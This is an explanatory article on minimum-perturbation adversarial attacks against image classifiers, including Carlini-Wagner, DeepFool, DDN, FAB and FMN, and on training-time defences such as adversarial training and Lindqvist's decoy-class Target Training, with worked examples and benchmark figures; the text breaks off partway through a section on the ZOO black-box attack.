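# Training-time defences against minimum-perturbation adversarial attacks on image classifiers

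## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and the size of a change

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of categories, such as the ten digits. An adversarial example is a picture that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier puts it in the wrong category. Minimum-perturbation attacks search for the smallest alteration that does this. An intruder can use them, but researchers mostly use them to measure robustness, because a more robust classifier takes a larger change to fool. Training-time defences against these attacks change the pictures or labels from which the classifier learns. The goal is for the search to find only changes that are large, harmless or easy to detect.

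Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network they studied and every picture they tried, they found a nearly identical picture that the network misclassified. Random noise was much less effective. A network still classified about half of the handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth that size reduced its accuracy to zero.

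A common example of the danger is a self-driving car that misreads an altered road sign. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that real attackers may have little financial motive for such attacks. They give other reasons for the research: a determined attacker's failure is good evidence about the worst case, which random testing can easily miss, and the gap between human and machine performance on adversarial images is one measure of how much machine vision still has to improve.

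### From pixels to a predicted class

To a computer a greyscale picture is a list of numbers, one for each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel. The classifiers that matter here are neural networks, which pass these numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic and put out one raw score for each class. The raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, so that class j gets

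pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

where z stands for the logits. The online textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* works this through for a tiny picture that could show a cat, a chicken or a dog. Logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, and the predicted class is the most probable one, chicken. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the class with the largest logit always wins.

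An attacker therefore has to overcome the correct class's lead over its nearest rival. In the example, chicken leads cat by 1.2. The boundary between two classes consists of the pictures for which their logits tie for highest. An attack on a correctly classified picture succeeds when it moves the picture across such a boundary.

Training uses labelled examples to set the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers in its layers. A label is normally "one-hot", giving probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to all the others. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which for a one-hot label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. For the picture above, the loss is 0.37 if the correct class is chicken and 2.30 if it is dog. Each training step shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope of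 the loss along each logit equals the predicted probability minus the probability in the label. For a true chicken the slopes are 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10, so a step pushes the chicken's logit up and the other two down.

Cross-entropy also determines the best prediction when labels disagree. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a blurry photo that is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt. The expected loss is lowest when the network assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to those labels. Similarly, a network trained on identical copies of a picture under two different labels minimises its loss by splitting its probability between them. Several training-time defences rely on this.

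Training uses the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. One can also hold the parameters fixed and compute the slope with respect to each pixel. These slopes form a gradient that shows which small changes to the picture would increase the loss most, and most attacks use it.

This research repeatedly uses two small datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28×28 pixels in greyscale (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32×32 pixels in colour, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

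### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong answer, such as getting the chicken classified as a dog. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient, often less accurate way of running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the closest result. The smallest untargeted change is therefore never larger than the smallest targeted one. However, the untargeted attacker gives up control over which wrong class the picture ends up in, and some defences depend on that.

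Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they assume. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model and all its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the output, which may be a full set of probabilities or just the final class. Carlini and colleagues argue that evaluators should assume the attacker knows exactly how a defence works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which allows only the key to be secret. A defender can likewise keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

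### Measuring a change

Which change counts as smallest depends on the distance used to measure it. Nearly all the work on images uses one of four distances from a family called Lp norms. For example, an attacker might raise the first pixel of a four-pixel greyscale image by 0.3, lower the second by 0.4 and leave the other two unchanged.

| Distance | What it measures | Size of this change |
| --- | --- | --- |
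| L0 | the number of pixels that differ | 2 |
| L1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| L2 | the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| L∞ | the largest change to any single value | 0.4 |

The conventions for counting changed pixels and for scaling their values both cause confusion. Each pixel in a colour picture has three values, and Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once under L0 if any of the three has changed. Image files usually store values from 0 to 255, so an L∞ limit of 8/255, the most common one for CIFAR-10, allows every value in the picture to change by up to 8 steps, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some papers write this limit as 8.

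Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of these distances matches human perception perfectly. Carlini and colleagues still defend using them, because a classifier that fails against small Lp changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too, though one that withstands them may also fail.

### How far, or how many

With a distance chosen, the minimal distance of a picture x with correct class y is

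d*(x) = min ‖δ‖ₚ, over all changes δ for which F(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ is still a valid picture

where ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the change and F is the classifier's final answer. A picture that the classifier already gets wrong has a minimal distance of zero. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write the condition in terms of the largest logit. For an ordinary classifier that comes to the same thing. It stops being the same once a defence adds a further step between the logits and the answer.

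An evaluator can use a minimum-perturbation attack, which naturally measures the distance to the nearest error, and report the average or median of d* over the test pictures. Alternatively, the evaluator can fix a budget ε and count how many pictures an attacker can get misclassified with changes no larger than ε. This calls for a fixed-budget attack, which tries to make the classifier as wrong as possible within that budget. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right after the attack. If the attack always finds an error when one exists within the budget, robust accuracy equals the share of pictures with d*(x) > ε.

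Average minimal distance and robust accuracy at a fixed budget can rank classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose classifier A has a minimal distance of 0.6 on every test image, while classifier B has 0.3 on half of them and 2.0 on the rest. B has the larger average distance, 1.15 against 0.6. But at a budget of 0.5, A has a robust accuracy of 100% and B only 50%. At a budget of 1.0, A drops to zero while B stays at 50%. Scionis and colleagues found that such reversals also happen with real models. When they moved the L2 budget away from its customary value on CIFAR-10, 17 defences changed rank by at least five places. They recommend plotting robust accuracy against every budget, a curve that can be computed directly from minimal distances.

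Nobody can compute d* exactly for a network of realistic size in reasonable time. Szegedy and colleagues described the exact problem as hard and used an approximation. When an attack finds a change of size 0.5 that fools the classifier, the true minimal distance is at most 0.5 and may be much less. Measured distances therefore err on the high side, as does measured robust accuracy, so one cannot tell from a good score alone whether the classifier is strong or the attack was weak.

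### Adversarial training, the standard comparison

The defence against which others have to measure themselves is adversarial training: attack the training pictures, keep their correct labels, and train on the result. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as a problem with two nested parts,

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

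where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, S for the set of changes within the budget and E for the average over labelled pictures. The inner part looks for the worst allowed change to each picture. The outer part adjusts the network so that even this change does little damage. Their networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried.

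Progress since then has been steady but resource-intensive. As of April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, after training with 300 million additional synthetic images. The second-ranked model shows how weaker attacks can overstate robustness. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks in use since 2020, which would have put it first, but a further attack cut that to 73.10%.

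The typical model is well behind these two. The 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averaged 53.44% robust accuracy at the L∞ budget of 8/255. Their accuracy on unaltered images averaged 87.49%, about 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Adversarial training also takes time, because it involves generating attacked images throughout, and it requires choosing an attack beforehand. *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (Lindqvist, 2020) gives both as reasons to look for alternatives.

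### How altered training data can defeat the search

Suppose a classifier is trained with a new method, and its accuracy now stays high under a minimum-perturbation attack that used to ruin it. This result could have three quite different explanations.

The true boundary may have moved away from most pictures, increasing d* for them, so that any attack has to make a larger change to cause an error. Adversarial training is meant to have this effect.

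The attack's search may also end at a point that does no damage. Lindqvist doubles the number of outputs to give each real class a decoy, and trains on every picture twice, once under each label. The nearest boundary is then likely to be the one between a class and its own decoy. An attack that crosses it changes the network's top-scoring output, but a final step counts the decoy as the real class, so the answer is still right. In a related design, the search ends at a planted point that the defender can recognise, so the system detects the attack. Both designs can work even if the nearest genuine error is no further away than before. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, tested a defence that combines decoy classes with adversarial training. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 58.61% under AutoAttack, but 29.52% when the attack steered away from both the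 real class and its decoy.

The search may also have failed. Training can cause gradient masking, where the network's gradients are close to zero around the training pictures or point in useless directions. An attack that follows these gradients then stops early or moves the wrong way, and returns a larger change than necessary. The adversarial examples are still as close as before, and Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker who knows about the defence may find them by querying the model as a black box or by following the gradient of a different loss.

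## How attacks search for the smallest change

As an image changes, a classifier's label stays the same until it flips at a boundary, so the label has no slope that an attack can follow towards the boundary. Minimum-perturbation attacks therefore replace the requirement that the label be wrong with a quantity that changes gradually. They differ mainly in which quantity they use and how they weigh it against the size of the change to the image.

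### Distance plus loss

Szegedy and colleagues began with a targeted problem: find the smallest L2 change r for which the network puts the picture x + r in a chosen class l, while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. They replaced it with an easier one,

minimise c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with x + r still a valid picture

The loss is the one used in training, usually cross-entropy, computed as if l were the correct label. It falls as the network gives l more probability. A larger change usually makes class l easier to reach, so reducing one term tends to increase the other, and the constant c sets the balance between them. If c is too large, the image hardly changes and keeps its old label. If it is too small, the search changes the image far more than necessary, giving l a very high probability. Szegedy and colleagues therefore solved the problem repeatedly, adjusting c each time.

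The search would find the smallest change if the loss were convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and the search may settle in one that is not the deepest. The adversarial example it finds is therefore close to the original image, but not always the closest.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the two-term form and tested different choices for each part. Their L2 attack solves

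minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·f(x′)

where x′ is the altered picture. The constant now multiplies the loss, so a larger c pushes harder towards misclassification. The function f can be anything that is zero or less exactly when the network gives the target class t. After comparing seven candidates, they based the attack on the gap between logits:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i, and κ is the confidence parameter, which they set to 0 in their main experiments. The picture from the previous section has logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. If dog is the target, the strongest competitor is chicken, so f is 2.2 − 0.3 = 1.9. It shrinks as dog catches up and reaches zero when the two tie. The outer maximum keeps f from falling below zero, so past the boundary only the distance term still has a slope. That term pulls the picture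 back towards the original, so the search settles at the boundary. In the untargeted version, f is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, which is 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2 in this example.

The attack works much better when its loss uses logits rather than probabilities. One of the seven candidate losses computed the same gap from softmax probabilities. With randomly chosen target classes on MNIST, it found an adversarial example in 44% of cases, while the logit version succeeded every time. Near the original picture, the target's probability is almost zero and hardly responds to small changes, but it climbs steeply near the boundary. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on. For another loss built on probabilities, the constant had to be about a million on average. The target's logit changes almost linearly between the original and the adversarial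 picture, so a single constant can work throughout.

The attack also has to keep pixels between 0 and 1. Clipping each pixel back into range after every step disturbs optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping inside the objective creates flat regions where a pixel far outside the range no longer has a gradient. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel as

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

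and searched over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel is valid for any w. At w = 0 it is 0.5, at w = 1 it is about 0.88, and it approaches 1 as w grows.

On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when the constant c was below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but made larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that works is usually a good choice. It gave a distance within 5% of the best over all values of c for 70% of pictures, and within 30% for 98%. They find this c by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of candidates. In their comparison of losses, they used 20 rounds of search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each. The search has to be repeated for every picture because the best constant varies widely. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran the attack on MNIST in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based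 L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* and found that the best constants ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000.

Local minima and pixel rounding also affect the distances measured for the attack. Gradient descent can get stuck in a poor local minimum, so the attack can start from several random points near the original image and keep the best result. Rounding pixels to the whole values that image files store can undo a very small change, so Carlini and Wagner repaired such cases by adjusting one pixel at a time and counted a success only after rounding.

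The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels. At first, every pixel is free to change. After each successful run, the L0 attack multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of f for that pixel to estimate how much it contributed to the misclassification. It resets the pixel with the lowest estimate to its original value, keeps it fixed, and runs the L2 attack again on the rest. When the L2 attack can no longer succeed, the L0 attack returns the last set of pixels that worked. The procedure cannot shrink this set further, but a different, smaller set may exist.

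L∞ is also hard to minimise because it depends only on the largest change, so its gradient acts on one pixel at a time. If two pixels have changed by almost the same amount, the search lowers one while the other rises, then the reverse, and makes no progress. The L∞ attack instead penalises every change above a threshold τ by the amount it exceeds τ. The threshold starts at 1. Each time the attack keeps all changes below τ, it cuts τ by 10% and repeats, until it can no longer keep them below τ.

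### DeepFool and the linear case

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) avoids the constant by treating the network as if it were linear, because the smallest L2 change that fools a linear classifier has an exact formula.

Suppose a classifier with two classes computes a score s(x) = w·x + b and chooses between the classes by the sign of the score. The boundary is where the score is zero. A change r alters the score by w·r. For a given length of r, this effect is greatest when r points along w or directly against it, and it then equals the length of r times the length of w. To bring a positive score s down to zero, the change therefore needs a length of at least s / ‖w‖₂. The change that achieves this is

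r = −s(x)·w / ‖w‖₂²

Take a picture with two pixels, weights (3, 4) and a score of 1. The length of the weight vector is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the L2 distance to the boundary is 1/5 = 0.2. The change itself is −(3, 4)/25 = (−0.12, −0.16). It lowers the score by 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1, exactly enough. Both pixels change, and the one with the larger weight changes more. Altering only the second pixel would take a change of 0.25. (The example assumes that both pixels have room to get darker; other distances give other answers.)

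The same example shows how the constant c affects the Carlini-Wagner attack. If the picture moves a distance t straight towards the boundary, the objective is t² + c(1 − 5t) until t reaches the boundary at 0.2, and t² beyond that. With c = 0.04, the minimum is at t = 0.1, so the attack stops halfway to the boundary and fails. When c is 0.08 or more, the minimum is on the boundary. The binary search over c would end near 0.08 here and find the same distance of 0.2 that the formula gives in one step.

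A real network is not linear, so one step usually misses the boundary. DeepFool therefore repeats the calculation until the predicted label changes. Each time, it replaces the score with a linear approximation whose weights are the score's gradient at the current picture, then takes the step given by the formula. The steps often end exactly on the boundary, so the attack multiplies the total change by 1.02 to cross it. In the two-pixel example, this gives a distance of 0.204 and a score of −0.02.

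With many classes there is a boundary between the current class y and every other class k. DeepFool estimates the distance to each one as

|Zₖ − Z_y| / ‖∇Zₖ − ∇Z_y‖₂

and steps towards the nearest. The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and the denominator measures how fast the gap closes as the picture changes. The nearest boundary need not belong to the runner-up. In the chicken picture, cat trails by 1.2 and dog by 1.9. If the gap to cat closes at a rate of 2 per unit of distance and the gap to dog at a rate of 5, the boundary with cat is 0.6 away and the boundary with dog only 0.38, even though dog has the lowest score.

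Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On one MNIST network it took 110 milliseconds per picture, while the method of Szegedy and colleagues took more than four seconds and found slightly larger changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that DeepFool is greedy and does not guarantee the smallest change. Each step moves towards the boundary from the picture's current position, and no part of the procedure moves it back towards the original.

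Published comparisons disagree on how much larger DeepFool's perturbations are than those of the Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner measured an average L2 distance of 0.85 for DeepFool and 0.17 for their own attack. Rony and colleagues, who trained a network of the same design, got 0.18 and 0.15. Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool, while Rony and colleagues used the one in Foolbox, a public library of attacks. The difference in software may explain the almost fivefold gap between their DeepFool results, though neither team tested this.

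### Faster and tighter searches

Later attacks tried to combine DeepFool's speed with the small distances of the Carlini-Wagner attack. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) sorts gradient-based minimum-norm attacks into three groups. Some, such as Carlini-Wagner, minimise a weighted sum of distance and loss. Others move along the decision boundary towards the point closest to the original image. The rest run a fixed-budget attack but continually adjust the budget.

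**DDN** (Decoupled Direction and Norm), the attack of Rony and colleagues, uses the gradient of the cross-entropy loss only to choose the direction of the change. If the current image fools the network, the attack shrinks the allowed distance by 5%, and otherwise it increases the distance by 5%. It then rescales the change to exactly that distance. Since the adjustment depends only on the predicted class, there is no constant to tune.

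Rony and colleagues compared the three attacks on ordinary networks, using 1,000 images from each dataset. In the table, a gradient computation is one calculation of the slopes for an image, which is the step that takes the most computation in these attacks.

| Attack | MNIST: mean L2 distance | MNIST: gradient computations | CIFAR-10: mean L2 distance | CIFAR-10: gradient computations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
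| Carlini-Wagner | 1.396 | 54,007 | 0.154 | 36,009 |
| DeepFool | 1.969 | 98 | 0.180 | 25 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.456 | 100 | 0.150 | 100 |

The means include only successful attacks, which makes DeepFool look better on MNIST, where it failed on about a quarter of the pictures. On ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, DDN took less than 10 minutes to attack 1,000 pictures, while Carlini-Wagner took more than 35 hours.

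The choice of attack can double a network's measured robust accuracy. At an L2 budget of 1.5, DeepFool reduced the ordinary MNIST network's accuracy to 81.8%. When Rony and colleagues used the smallest change that any of the three attacks had found for each picture, accuracy fell to 40.8%. For the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the figures were 93.1% and 67.3%. Neither network has a defence aimed at DeepFool. A high score under DeepFool alone is therefore poor evidence that a new defence works, even if the defence does not interfere with the search.

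*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) proposed **FAB** (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which adds the pull towards the original picture that DeepFool lacks. FAB makes the same linear approximation of the nearest boundary as DeepFool. It then finds two points on that approximate boundary, one closest to the current picture and one closest to the original, and moves to a weighted average of the two, going slightly further to make sure it crosses the boundary. Once the picture is misclassified, FAB moves it a tenth of the way back to the original and starts again from there, so the attack follows the boundary while getting closer to the original. A final search along the straight line to the original removes any remaining excess change.

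FAB's result also does not depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 does not change the classifier's predictions, but it makes the softmax probabilities so extreme that the cross-entropy gradient almost vanishes for correctly classified images. An attack that follows this gradient can fail for this reason alone. FAB divides a gap between logits by that gap's gradient, so the factor of 100 cancels out.

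**FMN** (Fast Minimum-Norm), by Pintor and colleagues, extends DDN's approach to L0, L1 and L∞. DDN always stretches or shrinks the change to the full allowed distance, which works badly when only a few pixels should change. FMN requires only that the change stay within that distance. For L0, it keeps the largest changes and sets the rest to zero. It also replaces the cross-entropy loss with the difference between logits. Until it finds an adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary with the linear formula, which would give 0.2 at once in the two-pixel example. After that, it reduces the allowed distance when the picture is misclassified and increases it otherwise, in smaller and smaller steps. In Pintor and colleagues' tests, FMN found smaller changes in less time than earlier attacks for L0, L1 and L∞, and was about equal to the best for L2.

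**σ-zero** is a gradient-based attack specifically for L0. It has become the main component of the strongest combined L0 test described below.

### Combining attacks

No single attack finds the smallest change on every picture. Since each successful attack gives an upper limit on the minimal distance, an evaluator can run several and keep the smallest result for each picture. Scionis and colleagues studied how best to do this with limited computation, which they measured in queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one. From a pool of seven attacks, including DDN, FMN and σ-zero, an automatic procedure repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack improved the combined result most per query. It could also use queries to restart attacks from random points or to aim them at particular wrong classes. They used 17 defended networks to choose the combinations and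 13 others to test them, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

With 12,000 queries per image, the combinations traced the curve of robust accuracy against budget at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 test networks for L1, on 12 for L2 and on 10 for L∞. AutoAttack was designed for a single budget, so this comparison partly favours minimum-perturbation attacks. The results were closer at AutoAttack's usual budgets, where average robust accuracy under the combinations was 1.5 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack for L2 and 0.6 points lower for L1, but 0.2 points higher for L∞. The largest difference was on an ImageNet network under L2, where robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination.

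The best mixture of attacks depends on the distance. For L0, the procedure gave 8,500 of the 12,000 queries to σ-zero, including its restarts and targeted runs. For L2, it gave DDN none. The procedure rewards an attack only for finding smaller changes than the others have already found, so this result does not mean that DDN is a poor attack. All the attacks in the pool use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that their method does not fairly test defences that mask gradients. Adding more of these attacks would not expose a defence that misdirects them all in the same way.

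### Where the search stops and which outputs it uses

Every attack described here searches for an image just past a decision boundary. DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses one, while the others, including Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0, cross and then move back towards the original image. They all end near the first boundary they find, and an untargeted attack succeeds if the image is assigned any other class. This criterion suits an ordinary classifier, where every such change of class is an error. Decoy classes exploit it by adding a boundary closer to the original image than any genuine error.

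Whether crossing the extra boundary counts as a success depends on which outputs the attack uses. The Carlini-Wagner attack compares the network's logits, DeepFool checks which output is largest, and FMN uses the sign of a difference between logits. All three treat the largest output as the classifier's answer. If the defence has a merging step after the network, these attacks omit it unless the attacker builds it in.

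Suppose the chicken picture goes through a network with three decoy classes. The real logits for cat, chicken and dog are still 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3, and those of their decoys are 0.9, 2.1 and 0.2. The untargeted Carlini-Wagner loss is only 0.1, the gap between chicken and its own decoy, so a very small change may be enough to put the decoy ahead. The attack then records a success, although the merging step still gives the answer "chicken". An attacker who knows about the merging step can instead compare the higher of the two chicken logits with the highest of the other four. That gap is 1.2, and it closes only when the picture moves into a real or decoy class for cat or dog.

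Even without this correction, a targeted attack on the same network is harder to divert. An attack that targets the real class dog succeeds only if it raises dog above all five other outputs, including chicken's decoy, and the final answer is then wrong.

Raising κ above 0 makes the attack less likely to stop at the first boundary, because the loss keeps falling until another output leads by κ. In the two-pixel example the required distance becomes (1 + κ)/5, which at κ = 1 is 0.4, twice the minimum. In the network with decoys, the untargeted attack can no longer finish with chicken's decoy barely ahead of chicken. The decoy could still gain a lead of κ, in which case the attack would again end harmlessly. But training on the same pictures under both labels pushes the two outputs towards equality, so a wide gap between them may be hard to find nearby. The search is then more likely to reach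 cat or dog and produce a real error, though with a larger change. A test at κ = 0 alone is therefore the most favourable to such a defence.

Carlini and Wagner also showed that pictures made with a higher κ are more likely to fool other networks. They trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, attacked one, and tested the resulting pictures on the other. The share that fooled the second network rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at about κ = 20, a value specific to these networks because κ is measured in logits. An attacker can therefore prepare high-confidence pictures on an ordinary network and try them on a defended one without using the defended network's logits or gradients.

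## Training on duplicated images with a second set of labels

Blerta Lindqvist of Aalto University in Finland proposed Target Training, the decoy-class defence, in 2020 and revised it in 2021. Most earlier defences changed the classifier, but Lindqvist leaves it almost as it was and tries to change where the attack ends up. Lindqvist's doctoral thesis, *Improving classifier robustness* (2025), is based on four papers and does not include the two on Target Training.

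### Doubling the batch and the outputs

Networks learn from small groups of images called batches. For a task with k classes, numbered from 0 to k − 1, Lindqvist gives the network 2k outputs and pairs each real class i with a decoy class i + k. Training then repeats four steps until the network stops improving:

1. Take a random batch of m images with their labels.
2. Add an exact copy of every image, which brings the batch to 2m.
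3. Keep the label i on each original and give its copy the label i + k.
4. Take one ordinary training step on the whole batch, using the standard cross-entropy loss.

MNIST has ten classes, so its decoys have the numbers 10 to 19. A batch of three digits becomes a batch of six:

| Image | Label of the original | Label of the copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a handwritten 0 | 0 | 10 |
| a handwritten 3 | 3 | 13 |
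| a handwritten 7 | 7 | 17 |

Because the two copies of the 3 are identical, the network minimises its loss by giving classes 3 and 13 a probability of one half each. The average loss therefore cannot fall below ln 2 (about 0.69), however well the network learns the digits, whereas an ordinary network's loss can approach zero.

To get from 2k probabilities back to k classes, the merging step adds each decoy's probability to that of its real class and picks the largest sum:

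F(x) = the class i, from 0 to k − 1, with the largest pᵢ + pᵢ₊ₖ

Adding each class's output to its decoy's can change the predicted class. Suppose a picture gets 0.30 for cat and 0.05 for cat's decoy, but 0.28 for dog and 0.27 for dog's decoy. Cat has the highest single output, but the final answer is dog, because dog's total is 0.55 and cat's is 0.35.

The last layer of Lindqvist's MNIST network takes 128 inputs, so ten more outputs add only 1,290 parameters, and the earlier layers stay the same. In the 2020 design, the network's last layer produced the 20 probabilities, and a separate calculation then merged them. In 2021 she made the merging step the final layer, so the full classifier outputs ten numbers again.

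### Why the copies should attract the attack

Lindqvist's argument starts from the two-term objective of Szegedy and colleagues. It runs as follows:

1. Untargeted gradient-based attacks minimise the sum of two terms: the size of the change and the network's loss on a wrong label. Lindqvist treats later attacks, including Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, as variations on this.
2. The size of the change is smallest at the original image, where it is zero. No other point can be closer to an image than the image itself, whichever Lp distance the attack uses.
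3. The loss on a wrong label is smallest for the wrong class with the highest probability. In an ordinary network, all the wrong classes have probabilities near zero and none stands out. After Target Training, the decoy does, because the network has learned that very image under the decoy's label.
4. The decoy therefore makes both terms small in the same place, and the attack converges on it. The attacker meant to accept any wrong class, but has in effect run an attack targeted at the decoy.
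5. The merging step counts the decoy as the real class, so the final answer is right.

If an ordinary network gives its most likely wrong class a probability of 0.001, the cross-entropy loss on that label is 6.9 at the original image, and the attack has to change the image considerably to reduce it. A decoy with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of only 0.69 at the original image. The argument assumes that the attack accepts the decoy as a wrong answer, which is the main point in dispute.

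Lindqvist printed the output probabilities for one CIFAR-10 image of each class, before and after a Carlini-Wagner L2 attack at κ = 0. Four of the ten are:

| Image | Real class, before | Decoy, before | Real class, after | Decoy, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 0.602 | 0.398 | 0.470 | 0.528 |
| ship | 0.537 | 0.455 | 0.457 | 0.539 |
| dog | 0.482 | 0.518 | 0.511 | 0.488 |
| truck | 0.471 | 0.529 | 0.503 | 0.497 |

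In all ten images, the attack swapped the order of the two paired outputs and changed almost nothing else. In five of them, the decoy already had the higher probability on the original image, and the attack raised the real class above it. The cat's two probabilities add up to 1.000 before the attack and 0.998 after it, so the merging step gives the same answer. The merged answer also stays the same for the deer, which the network mistook for a horse, with a combined horse probability of 0.840 before the attack and 0.843 after it.

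The ten MNIST examples show more clearly how little the attack has to change the outputs. On the unaltered digits, the split between the paired outputs ranged from nearly even to 0.776 against 0.224. After the attack, all the pairs were close to a tie (probabilities between 0.457 and 0.543), as expected at κ = 0.

Target Training avoids the two drawbacks of adversarial training that led Lindqvist to look for an alternative. It needs no attacked images, and the defender does not have to guess which attack will be used, so long as the attack minimises distance. Adversarial training can fail badly against an attack that was not used in training. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet network on attacks that take a single step along the gradient. It classified 74.5% of images correctly under such an attack at a perturbation limit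 of 8/255, but only 3.0% when the attack took many small steps instead.

### Results against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool

Lindqvist used small networks to show that the defence does not depend on a large one. The CIFAR-10 network has six convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, and the MNIST network has two. She did not add shifted or mirrored images to the training data, although this is common on CIFAR-10. The undefended versions, with ten outputs each, correctly classified 84.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 99.1% of MNIST test images. She assumed an untargeted, gradient-based attacker who knows the classifier and how the defence works.

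For comparison, Lindqvist trained the same networks adversarially, with a procedure modelled on that of Kurakin and colleagues. They had replaced half of each batch of 32 images with attacked versions and given those less weight in the loss. She kept all the originals and added an attacked version of each, with its correct label. She chose this procedure over Mądry and colleagues' because theirs needs a high-capacity network.

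The accuracies in 2021 were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: Target Training | CIFAR-10: adversarial training | CIFAR-10: undefended | MNIST: Target Training | MNIST: adversarial training | MNIST: undefended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.7% | – | 84.3% | 98.6% | – | 99.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 0 | 84.8% | 22.8% | 8.5% | 96.9% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| DeepFool | 86.6% | 24.0% | 8.6% | 94.9% | 5.2% | 2.8% |

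On CIFAR-10, the defended network was more accurate under both attacks than the undefended network was on unaltered images, partly because Target Training also raised accuracy on unaltered images by 2.4 points. DeepFool then lowered it by only 0.1 points and Carlini-Wagner by 1.9. On MNIST, Target Training lowered accuracy on unaltered digits by half a point, and the two attacks lowered it by another 3.7 and 1.7 points. The 2020 experiments had given nearly the same results, with CIFAR-10 accuracy of 85.6% under Carlini-Wagner and 86.6% under DeepFool.

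These figures give the share of images for which the final answer was correct on the version the attack returned. They are not robust accuracies at a fixed budget, because neither attack limits the size of the change. A perfect attack of this kind would reduce any ordinary classifier's accuracy to zero, so the measure does not reflect whether adversarial training makes the change needed to fool the classifier larger.

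### A black-box attack and a universal one

In 2020 Lindqvist also tested two attacks that use the search methods of Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool but differ from them in what the attacker knows or what the attack produces.

The ZOO attack, short for zeroth order optimisation, is a black-box version of Carlini-Wagner. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, designed it to estimate the gradient from a network's output probabilities. It finds the slope for one pixel value by raising it slightly, lowering it slightly, and comparing the results:

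slope ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

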